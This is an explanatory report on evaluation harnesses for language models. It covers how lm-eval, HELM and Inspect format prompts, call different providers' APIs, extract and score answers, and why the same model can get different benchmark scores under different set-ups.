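# Shared test software and common standards in AI evaluation: comparing models from different providers fairly

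## What is an evaluation harness, and why does a benchmark need one?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, responds to text with text. Its benchmark score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments use them to compare models from different companies. An evaluation harness is the software that runs the benchmark. It formats the tasks, sends them to a model, collects and scores the answers, and logs the run.

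*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, describes the benchmark as the "what" of an evaluation and the harness as the "how". A bug in the harness's marking code produces wrong scores even when the benchmark's questions are well designed, and correct code can't make up for badly written questions.

A file of exam questions doesn't specify how to word the instructions, whether to show the model solved examples first, how long the reply may be, or what to do with a reply that never names an option. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many popular benchmarks are older than the practice of testing models with written prompts, so their creators never wrote code for running them this way. Even well-organized datasets have irregularities. In ARC,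 a set of school science questions, almost every item has four options, but one has five. Somebody has to write code that handles all this, and when two groups write it separately, the same model can get two different scores.

### One question, from file to score

MMLU, a test of general knowledge that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), covers 57 subjects and has 14,079 test questions. One of its sample questions, from high school mathematics, asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B, because 100 − 25 + 1 = 76. Someone who forgets to count both ends would get 75, which is option A.

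The harness first loads the item, which consists of a question, its options and the correct answer. Datasets store these differently. HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, records the correct option as a position counted from zero, so the harness has to convert a stored 1 into the letter B before marking answers.

It then fills in a prompt template, a text with gaps for the parts that change. The template for MMLU looks roughly like this:

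```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about {subject}.
{up to five solved questions}
{question}
{options}
Answer:
```

The solved questions are called few-shot examples, and a test without them is zero-shot. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five for each subject, so that every model gets the same ones.

Before it sends the prompt, the harness sets the sampling parameters, which govern how the model picks its words. A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and the software turns those scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The temperature, written T, controls how far the choice favours the likeliest tokens. If z_i is the raw score of token i, its probability is

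p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "B" twice the probability of "A". At 0.5, "B" becomes four times as probable. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable token is chosen almost every time, and harnesses treat a setting of exactly zero as an instruction to choose that token. The sample task in *olmo-eval* (2026), a harness from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses a temperature of 0.0. A harness also limits the length of the reply and may specify text at which the model should stop.

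The harness then calls the model. The company that trained the model (the developer) may not be the company that serves it to users (the provider). For example, a cloud company can serve a model trained by Meta. Programs reach a hosted model through the provider's API, an interface for sending requests and getting replies. Each provider has its own format, so the harness includes an adapter for each one, which translates standard requests into that format and translates the replies back.

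What comes back is not yet an answer. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, they did not use a written reply. They looked at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and took the highest as its choice. For a longer answer y made of tokens y_1 to y_m, following a prompt x, a harness can add up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(y | x) = Σ_k log P(y_k | x, y_1, …, y_{k−1})

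The harness can also drop the letters and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "75", "76", "22" and "23" as continuations of the question, which is known as the cloze format. Both methods need access to the probabilities, which many providers do not give. According to the provider table in EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, the adapters for OpenAI's chat models and for Anthropic's models handle only generated text. For those models, the harness must let the model write a reply, such as "There are 76 numbers, so the answer is B", and search it for the letter.

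The scorer turns the extracted answer into a mark. Here it compares the model's answer, B, with the correct answer, B, and records a 1. Multiple choice is popular largely because this step is easy. A correct answer to an open question can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of the field. A scorer for open questions may run a program against test cases or ask a second language model, the grader model, to mark the answer.

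After the last question, the harness averages the marks, either over all the questions together or by taking the mean of the subject scores. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in one subject and 750 of 1,500 in another, its accuracy over all the questions is 840 / 1,600, or 52.5%, but the mean of its two subject scores is 70%. MMLU's official script pools all the questions, and Biderman and colleagues note that the choice moves MMLU results by several percentage points. A harness should also report how uncertain the average is, but only 22.8% of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined could do so.

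Finally, the harness writes a log. A good log records the run's settings and, for every question, the exact prompt, the full reply and the score. Readers can then check whether a low score came from wrong answers or from replies that the scorer failed to parse, and they can rescore the replies without paying for another run.

### The design of Inspect

Inspect is the open-source harness of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute's *Tutorial* describes an evaluation as a "task" with three parts. The dataset holds samples, each with an input and a target, the solver produces an answer to each sample, and the scorer marks the answer.

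For HellaSwag, in slightly simplified form, the task and three runs of it look like this:

```
task hellaswag:
    dataset = HellaSwag questions, options shuffled with seed 42
    solver  = multiple_choice()
    scorer  = choice()

inspect eval hellaswag.py --model openai/gpt-6-sol
inspect eval hellaswag.py --model anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6
inspect eval hellaswag.py --model google/gemini-2.5-pro
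```

Only the model name changes between the runs. The `multiple_choice()` solver fills the template and calls the model, and `choice()` compares the letter in the reply with the target. The seed fixes the random shuffle, so all three models get the options in the same order. The adapters handle everything specific to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the task's author doesn't have to deal with it.

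Even with identical commands, models may not be treated the same way. Inspect has a ready-made scorer that uses a grader model, and unless the user names a grader, the model being tested grades its own answers. With that scorer, the three commands above would use three different graders. The tutorial's example avoids this by naming a separate grader on the command line.

The solver slot can hold much more than a single call. Many current tests require a model to complete tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a program or finding a hidden string on a computer. For these, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it act as an agent by providing tools, memory and a control loop. With Inspect's built-in scaffold, `react()`, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. In one of the tutorial's examples, it works in an isolated computer environment with a limit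 of 30 messages and three attempts at the answer. A tester can replace `react()` with a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code and still choose the model separately, which makes it possible to change either the scaffold or the model while keeping the other fixed.

The term "harness" has no settled meaning. Many writers use it for what this report calls the scaffold. In Ai2's olmo-eval, it means the provider, tools and scaffold together, separate from the task. The survey *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for all the layers, arguing that in a test of agents the browser, operating system and reset procedure are also part of the system being measured.

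### Where shared harnesses came from

At first, researchers wrote a script for each experiment, and the scripts were hard for others to reproduce. Shared test suites were the first remedy. GLUE, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine English sentence-understanding tasks, came with a public leaderboard and a scoring website that relied partly on private answers. Each team ran its own system on the test data and uploaded the results. The teams therefore shared a benchmark and a scorer, but no harness. This worked when researchers usually trained a system on examples of the task before testing it, and the test inputs were plain sentences.

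It became less workable after 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that one general model could attempt many tasks from a prompt alone, which made the prompt part of the test. OpenAI's paper described most of its set-up but came without the code, so others who wanted to compare their models with GPT-3 had to reconstruct the procedure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, originally built the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, to make that comparison. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* explains that small details of implementation often determine a score, so results from one codebase do not carry over to another. It recommends running every model on the same inputs with the same code.

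lm-eval takes no position on which benchmarks matter. It does have views on how to run each one, and its order of preference is a little surprising. Where the people who train models agree on a procedure, the maintainers adopt it, and the benchmark's own official code comes second. Biderman and colleagues defend this on practical grounds: trainers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and many of them do not let outsiders run their models, so the only way to get a matching set-up is to copy theirs. It also means that the companies under test have a hand in the default settings of the test.

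Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models built HELM to fill gaps in published test results. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) collected the published results for 30 well-known models and found that the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tests. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. The Stanford team ran the models itself, using the same few-shot prompts for all of them, and raised the average to 96.0%. This took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in commercial API fees and about 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processors, which helps explain why nobody had done it before. Besides accuracy, HELM measured other properties, including bias, toxicity and how well a model's confidence matched its results.

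The UK institute released Inspect in May 2024. According to hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, notes on a talk by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, it was built to make large evaluations of the most advanced models reproducible, with a single command to run almost any benchmark. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Allaire describes Inspect as a common technical base for governments, researchers and AI companies. A companion collection now offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have built work on Inspect.

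Two of these three harnesses are in active development. EleutherAI released version 0.4.13 of lm-eval on August 31, 2026. Inspect reached version 0.3.287 on October 31, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases in that month. The third, HELM, is winding down. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since June 1, 2026, and its leaderboards take no new evaluations. The code still runs, but the policy warns that tests may break as providers change their APIs and retire models. Inspect's October releases show some of the work needed to keep up with such changes. One repaired requests to the search company Perplexity, which had begun to fail after Perplexity moved its models to a different API. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. In the 57 projects, 41.4% of the problems that users reported arose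 where the harness connects to outside models, datasets and graders, while about 8% were errors in computing the scores.

### Interoperability and standardisation

One of the two aims behind these projects is interoperability, the ability of models, tests and results made by different groups to work together without being rewritten. For example, Harbor is an open framework for testing agents that is separate from Inspect and has its own registry of benchmarks, but an add-on package lets users run benchmarks from that registry inside Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute lists benchmarks that can be run this way, including FeatureBench, a set of 200 software-development tasks.

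Standardisation means different groups agree to make the same choices. In 2024 Ai2 published OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, because papers were scoring the same models on the same benchmarks with different prompt formats and ways of posing the task. OLMES specifies those choices in a public document.

Laboratories can have compatible software without comparable scores, or comparable scores without compatible software. If two laboratories both run MMLU in Inspect, but one uses five solved examples at temperature 0 and the other uses none at temperature 1, their scores will not be comparable. Two others can get comparable scores by following OLMES exactly, even if their programs cannot read each other's files, but neither could check the other's run without first writing a converter for its logs.

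## Why does the same model get different scores on the same benchmark?

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B had scored 48.8% on MMLU, about 15 points below the figure in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, investigated by running eight models through three versions of the MMLU code: lm-eval, which the leaderboard used; HELM; and the original script by the Berkeley team behind the benchmark, which Meta had adapted for its paper. All three used the same questions and put five solved examples before each one.

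| | Original script | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the subject | Yes | Yes, with an extra space | No |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
| What counts as the model's answer | The most probable of the four letters | The most probable token in the whole vocabulary | The most probable of the four full answers, letter and text |
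| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differ by only a few words, but the scoring rules are quite different. The original script compared the probabilities of the answer letters, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done with GPT-3, so a model could get the mark even if it would have written something else. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most probable next token is "Zygote", which is not an option. The original script ignores "Zygote" and can still award the mark, while HELM treats it as the model's answer and gives zero.

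lm-eval compared whole answers, such as "A. It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism", by adding up the log-probabilities of all their tokens. Long answers suffer under this rule. Suppose one option has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has ten, each with a probability of 0.8. The short option has a total probability of 0.5³ = 0.125 and the long one 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, so the short one wins, although the model found each token of the long one easier to predict. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens would reverse the result, and whether to do so is one more choice for the harness's developers.

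No fixed correction converts the scores in one column of the table into those in another. LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower under lm-eval, while GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model from EleutherAI, scored at least seven points higher. The ranking changed too. lm-eval put Falcon-40B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, almost four points ahead of LLaMA 65B, while HELM put LLaMA ahead by 6.6 points and the original script put it ahead by 7.8.

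Hugging Face did not test each difference separately, so its results don't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scoring rule. A bug may also have contributed. A user reported in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, that a tokenization fault in the leaderboard's version of lm-eval was lowering the scores of LLaMA-based models by around five points on average. Contributors to lm-eval rewrote its MMLU task to follow the original script, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard.

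That settled the LLaMA case, but MMLU scores remained hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for reporting scores obtained with non-standard prompting techniques. A mismatch between the prompt and the scoring rule can still affect newer models' scores. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Asking for a written answer gave 77.2% without solved examples and 75.2% with five. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options after a plain prompt gave 75.8%.

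The fourth way gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. Verma wrapped the question in a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's, and read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply. The model did not reliably put its letter there, so the scorer was often reading the wrong token. The gap between this method and written answers was 56 points for Qwen3-14B and 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, but 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so a tester who checked only Mistral would have seen little wrong with the method.

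### When does the wording of the prompt matter?

GPQA-Diamond has a very simple format, with 198 graduate-level science questions and four options for each. But Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, found that four popular libraries each run it differently.

| Library | Instructions to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval (one of several templates) | Think step by step | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
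| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step; end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as one of the four letters | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

A system message is a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. In its own runs, Epoch AI leaves it empty and uses each model's default API temperature, so the temperature may differ from model to model.

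Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. On 198 questions, that is a gap of about twelve answers, which is not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Epoch AI thinks the prompt now has little effect on simple benchmarks for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Consistent with this, most of the GPQA scores that developers reported were close to Epoch AI's own results, even though the developers had not all used the same set-up.

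A test of this size could easily miss an effect of two or three points, though. NVIDIA ran a more sensitive test for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one of its models. It varied the prompts' wording, amount of instruction, question position and answer format, and averaged eight runs per prompt to cancel out most of the random variation. On GPQA, the prompts' averages had a standard deviation of 0.42 points for NVIDIA's model, 0.59 for a Qwen3 model and 1.91 for the smaller gpt-oss model.

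Effects of that size are harmless when two models are ten points apart. At the top of the table they are not. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results of September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.20% and Grok 4.6 94.70%. If these models respond to a change of prompt as much as the ones NVIDIA tested, a different template could put them in a different order. (Vals AI, a company that tests models, has since stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores are so close to the ceiling.)

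Prompt changes affect weaker models more. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that on MMLU, small models were more sensitive to the prompt than large ones, and base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, were more sensitive than their chat versions. Adding one solved example removed much of this sensitivity, but the order of solved examples can also change the score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Results from one model and five orders are weak evidence of the typical effect, but the lowest score came from the order in the source file, which a tester would be most likely to use.

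### Replies that the harness cuts off or misreads

Much larger errors occur when an answer never reaches the scorer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found single settings that moved a score by more than 80 points. One benchmark, RedSage-Bench, cut off every reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before answering, and the reasoning contained a line break, so its replies came back empty. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

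Another benchmark, SecEval, limited replies to five tokens. The team accessed GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because the extraction code found a few correct letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

A low limit on reply length can produce a misleading score that looks plausible, which is harder to notice than a score of 0.3%. In Verma's experiments with the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens. That would be believable for a mediocre model, but 59.2% of its replies had reached the limit. At 1,024 tokens almost none did, and the score was 93.2%.

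Complete replies can be scored wrongly too. Verma saved one set of GSM8K replies and scored it with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working and gave 54.6%.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats replies that contain no usable answer. On one task, Berriche and colleagues could find a usable answer in only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were right. The benchmark's code left the other replies out of the average, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting them as wrong would have given 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of the model's ability, and it scored 70.9% after the team fixed the procedure.

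As with LLaMA and Falcon, the scoring method can change which model wins. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the harness extracted an answer from its text and 86.6% when it compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 fell from 85.9% to 59.2%, so it led Gemma-4 by 40 points under the first method and trailed by 27 under the second. Berriche and colleagues then built a common harness for all eight benchmarks, and nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one of them. They don't present the new order as the true one, since their harness also reflects choices that others could reasonably make differently.

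### One loss, two perplexities

Sometimes two scores are both correct and only the unit differs. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A harness goes through the text, takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, and adds these up into a total loss, L. It then divides by the length of the text, N, and takes the exponential:

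perplexity = exp(L / N)

The formula leaves open whether N counts tokens or words. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, a project that collects evaluation results in one format, give an example in which Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text, from the same total loss. These figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word. For a passage of 100 words and 128 tokens, the total loss would be about 217.4, and

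exp(217.4 / 128) ≈ 5.47

exp(217.4 / 100) ≈ 8.79

Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. To calculate it, the scripts that come with GPTQ, a compression method, divide the model's total loss by the number of tokens, while lm-eval divides by the number of words or bytes. Someone who compressed Llama-2-7B, measured a per-word perplexity of 8.79 with lm-eval and compared it with a published per-token figure of 5.47 would conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, even if it had changed nothing.

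There is also no single factor for converting between perplexity per token and per word, because models split text into tokens differently. For OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, perplexity is 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only about 1.05 tokens per word. If two models have the same total loss on a text, the one that splits it into more tokens gets the lower perplexity per token. Dividing the loss by the number of words or bytes instead avoids this problem when comparing different models.

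### Rerunning HELM

Even with the same harness and recipe, a model may not get the same score twice. Batzner and colleagues reran three models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared their scores with the official ones question by question. In most of the 42 comparisons, the large majority of scores agreed, and the exceptions had several causes.

On Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, no comparison was possible. The official run and the new one each had 1,000 questions, numbered identically, but no questions in common. HELM uses pandas, a data-handling library, to build a table of candidate pairs, then chooses rows with a fixed random seed. Between the two runs, a change in pandas altered the order of the rows, so the seed picked the same positions but got different questions. The team confirmed this by running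 HELM with the old and new versions of the library. They had matched results using a code computed from the text of each question and its answer. Matching by question number would have compared answers to unrelated questions without any warning.

On a test of simple logical reasoning, Pythia's official score was zero because all its replies were empty. Line breaks were again the problem. Each reply began with a line break, and under the recipe the harness stopped there, leaving no text to score. In the rerun, which used different software to serve the model, the replies contained text and received a low score.

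On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed for all three models. Its recipe sets the temperature to 1.0, so replies vary at random. If a model has probability p of getting a question right on any one run, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.04, this is 0.0016 + 0.9216, or about 92%. We would therefore expect about this much agreement from random sampling on questions that the models rarely get right. The match with the formula is only approximate because the official records hold one reply per question and the new ones hold five. Some smaller disagreements remain, mostly for Pythia, and the records don't contain enough about how the official run served the model to explain them.

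### How often do harnesses go wrong?

All of these are individual cases. For a broader picture, Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 bug reports, feature requests and questions that users of their 57 harnesses had filed on GitHub by January 6, 2026. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 by hand. They then adjusted the instructions for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, until its labels largely matched theirs, and had it label the rest. Of the total, 16,560 concerned the running of evaluations. The researchers sorted these by cause:

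| Cause | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| A feature that users need does not exist | 24.3% |
| Missing, incomplete or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing checks on inputs, outputs or internal state | 17.2% |
| Errors in scoring or averaging code | 8.3% |
| Changes or outages in outside libraries and services | 7.6% |
| Settings that get lost or have bad defaults | 7.0% |
| Incompatible platform, Python version or hardware | 5.2% |
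| A basic design that blocks a needed change | 3.3% |
| Components that disagree about data formats | 3.0% |
| Mishandled memory, processors or connections | 2.9% |

The remaining 1.3% fitted none of the categories. Many of the reports are not about faults, and a request for a new feature counts as much as a bug that corrupts every score. The 8.3% for scoring errors, roughly 1,370 reports, is probably too low, because a wrong score looks like any other score and users are less likely to notice and report it than a crash.

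Zhao and colleagues describe several errors that people found only by chance or by comparison. lm-eval once gave Llama-3.1-8B almost perfect scores for summarization, and nobody noticed the error until a user compared the scores with published results. Its code for BBQ, a test of social bias, recognized only a fixed set of "unknown" answers, so it scored more than 8,000 answers wrongly when a user ran it on data with a different set. Llama-2-7B scored 61.5% or 7.0% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, depending on which of two supported programs ran the model.

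### What to pin for a rerun

Testers seldom publish enough to repeat a run. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of their eight benchmarks and could not reconstruct 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. In the results that Batzner and colleagues collected, the average source gave the temperature for only 23% of its entries. For a rerun to match, the following have to be the same:

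- the questions themselves, which means the dataset version, the selected items and the versions of the libraries that select them (a code computed from each question's text will show whether they match);
- the full prompt, including the chat template, the system message, and the solved examples and their order;
- the exact version of the model, with its tokenizer and numerical precision;
- the program that runs the model and its settings, since Verma found that changing only the code for one step of the computation altered the text of 39 to 55% of replies;
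- the temperature and other sampling settings, the random seed where the provider supports one, the number of replies per question, the token limit, the stopping rule and the reasoning effort;
- the scoring method, including whether it uses probabilities or written answers, the extraction rule and the grader model with its own prompt and settings;
- the treatment of empty, cut-off and unreadable replies and of failed requests;
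- the way of averaging, including the unit for measures such as perplexity;
- the exact version of the harness, because its defaults fill in whatever the tester has left unspecified.

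## How can one harness test models from many providers?

A tester can hold constant only the settings that a provider's API accepts. A harness handles the differences between APIs with adapters, which translate between each API's format and one internal format for requests and replies.

UK AISI's *Model APIs*, the UK AI Security Institute's instructions for adding a provider to Inspect, reduces the common interface to one function:

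```
generate(input, tools, tool_choice, config) → output
```

Every adapter accepts four arguments. The first is the input, which is the conversation so far as a list of messages. The second lists the tools the model may call, and the third sets whether it has to call one. The fourth is the configuration, which holds settings such as the temperature and the token limit. An adapter can also store the raw request and reply in the log, so that readers can check what the provider received.

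### What adapters translate

Some of the adapter's work is only rearranging data. Some providers don't accept consecutive user messages, so the adapter merges them into one. OpenAI's older API returns text and tool calls in one message, while its newer API returns a list of separate items, so the adapter converts both to the same format.

Using one harness is harder when a provider doesn't support a feature, such as tool calling, for a model. Inspect can emulate tool calling by describing the tools in the prompt and asking the model to write its calls between XML tags. UK AISI's *Model Providers* warns that the results vary with the model and the complexity of the tools. Inspect uses this emulation by default for Llama models on Microsoft's Azure AI service, so a Llama model could score lower on an agent benchmark there than at a provider with native tool calling.

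Other settings are not available from every provider. Meta's API does not support stop sequences or token probabilities, so the adapter drops them with a warning. A benchmark may require the model to call a tool at a certain point, but Meta's API always lets the model decide whether to call one, and DeepSeek's does the same while its models are reasoning. Even temperature is no longer universal. Anthropic's API rejects it starting with the version dated October 21, 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses fixed sampling, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept it. A protocol that sets the temperature to 0 for every model can't include these three.

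Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model should reason before it answers, looks more uniform than it is. Inspect offers one scale for all providers and converts it to whatever each API accepts. The conversions in UK AISI's *Reasoning* have these effects:

| Model | Tester asks for low | Tester asks for medium | Tester asks for max | Tester sets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | low | medium | max | medium |
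| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | medium | max | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low | medium | high | medium |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | low, which DeepSeek currently runs as high | high | max | high |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | high | high | high | no reasoning |
| Kimi K3 | max | max | max | max |

A tester who asks all six for medium effort gets it from three of them. If the tester leaves the setting out, even models from the same company can run at different effort levels, because Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium. Two companies may also use the same word for quite different amounts of reasoning.

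Software between the harness and the model can also change token limits. LiteLLM, a program that gives access to many providers through one interface, limits replies from Claude models to 4,096 tokens unless the request sets a different limit. Inspect's adapter for LiteLLM raises that to at least 32,000. Adapters also have faults, and the UK AI Security Institute fixed one that had cut off long Gemini replies at an output cap.

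Refusals are the most awkward to translate. Meta's API has three ways of signalling that its content policy blocked a prompt, and the adapter turns all three into one standard code. If the model itself writes a refusal, there is no code, and the scorer has to recognize the refusal from the text. Meta also restricts customers who repeatedly violate its policy. Their streamed requests then get a refusal for every prompt, which a careless tester could mistake for extreme caution in the model.

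With Anthropic's Claude 5 models, a separate classifier can decline a request, and Inspect has an option to pass declined requests to another Claude model. This makes it easier to get a full set of answers, but the resulting score combines the answers of two models.

### Chat Completions and the cost of lost reasoning

The usual way to avoid writing so many adapters is to use OpenAI's Chat Completions format, in which a request is a list of messages with roles such as system, user and assistant. Other companies copied it so widely that the programmer Simon Willison called it an ad-hoc standard in *OpenAI API*. Inspect, for example, uses OpenAI's client software to reach DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Together AI, Fireworks AI and several others.

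The copies differ. Willison (2025) complained in December about dozens of slightly incompatible versions and wished for a written specification with a test suite. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's version has only some of the features of Anthropic's own API.

A bigger problem for testing is that the format is older than reasoning models. When a reasoning model uses tools, the harness makes a new request after each tool call. OpenAI's Chat Completions API loses the model's reasoning between requests, while the newer Responses API preserves it. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, with the same prompt and set-up. Coffey and Mital report a 5% improvement for GPT-5 on tau-bench, where the model acts as a customer-service agent. Both figures come from OpenAI, which wants developers to switch to the new API.

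The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a much larger gap, 23 points, for its M2 model. Epoch AI describes this as the difference between MiniMax's own API and standard Chat Completions. MiniMax (2025) is more specific about what it compared, which was M2 with its earlier reasoning kept and M2 with that reasoning discarded:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
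| Tau^2, a version of tau-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

Suppose M2 is helping a customer who wants to exchange two items. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so M2 plans to collect the details of both items before acting, then looks up the order. The harness sends back the conversation with the order attached. If the request has no place for M2's earlier reasoning, M2 receives the lookup and its result but not the plan. After every tool call, it has to work out the plan again or act without one.

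MiniMax does not explain why the loss is ten times as large on Tau^2 as on SWE-bench Verified. One possible reason is that progress on a coding task stays visible in edited files and test results, while a plan for handling a customer may exist only in the model's reasoning.

The 23-point drop therefore comes from losing the reasoning, and a harness can avoid it without giving up the format. MiniMax has since added a field for reasoning to its Chat Completions-compatible API, and the model keeps its earlier reasoning if the harness sends that field back. A format that supports reasoning doesn't help if the harness leaves the reasoning out. MiniMax found that many applications did this with Anthropic's format, which already had a place for it.

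Many companies do not want customers to read their models' reasoning. According to Coffey and Mital, OpenAI hides raw reasoning because it may contain false or harmful material and because showing it would help competitors. Goedecke, in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API*, argues that hiding it is the API's main purpose. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains how providers hide the reasoning by encrypting it. The provider sends the customer a block of data that the customer can't read or modify, and the customer returns it with the next request so that the model can continue. This is enough for a fair score, but a tester who wants to know why the model failed will find only the encrypted block in the log, perhaps with a summary.

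### Open specifications

OpenAI released Open Responses, a shared specification based on its Responses API, on January 15, 2026, according to the project's changelog. The specification comes with a compliance test. One developer quoted in InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) found it "slightly ironic, but practical" to build an open standard on OpenAI's API.

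The Open Responses *Specification* lists easier evaluation among its aims, and several of its rules would help a tester. A reply that runs out of tokens must have the status "incomplete". Errors have types, which let a harness tell a busy server from a badly formed request. A tester can also forbid the server to shorten a long conversation, and the server must then return an error if the conversation doesn't fit.

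The rules on reasoning are weaker. A provider may return reasoning as plain text, in encrypted form or as a summary, but all three are optional, so a provider could comply fully without giving the harness any reasoning to send back.

Early adopters included Hugging Face, Vercel, the aggregator OpenRouter, and three programs for running models on one's own computers: LM Studio, Ollama and vLLM. Mozilla.ai's software library any-llm also implements it, as described in its documentation page *Responses*. Unlike their Chat Completions APIs, Meta's and xAI's Responses-style APIs carry encrypted reasoning from one request to the next.

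But Inspect still has separate adapters for Anthropic and Google, and no format has become standard. OpenRouter (2026) offers a single MiniMax model in the Chat Completions, Responses and Anthropic Messages formats. IETF's *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2025) proposes extending the Responses API with features such as automatic switching between providers, but it is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard.

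### One model, many providers

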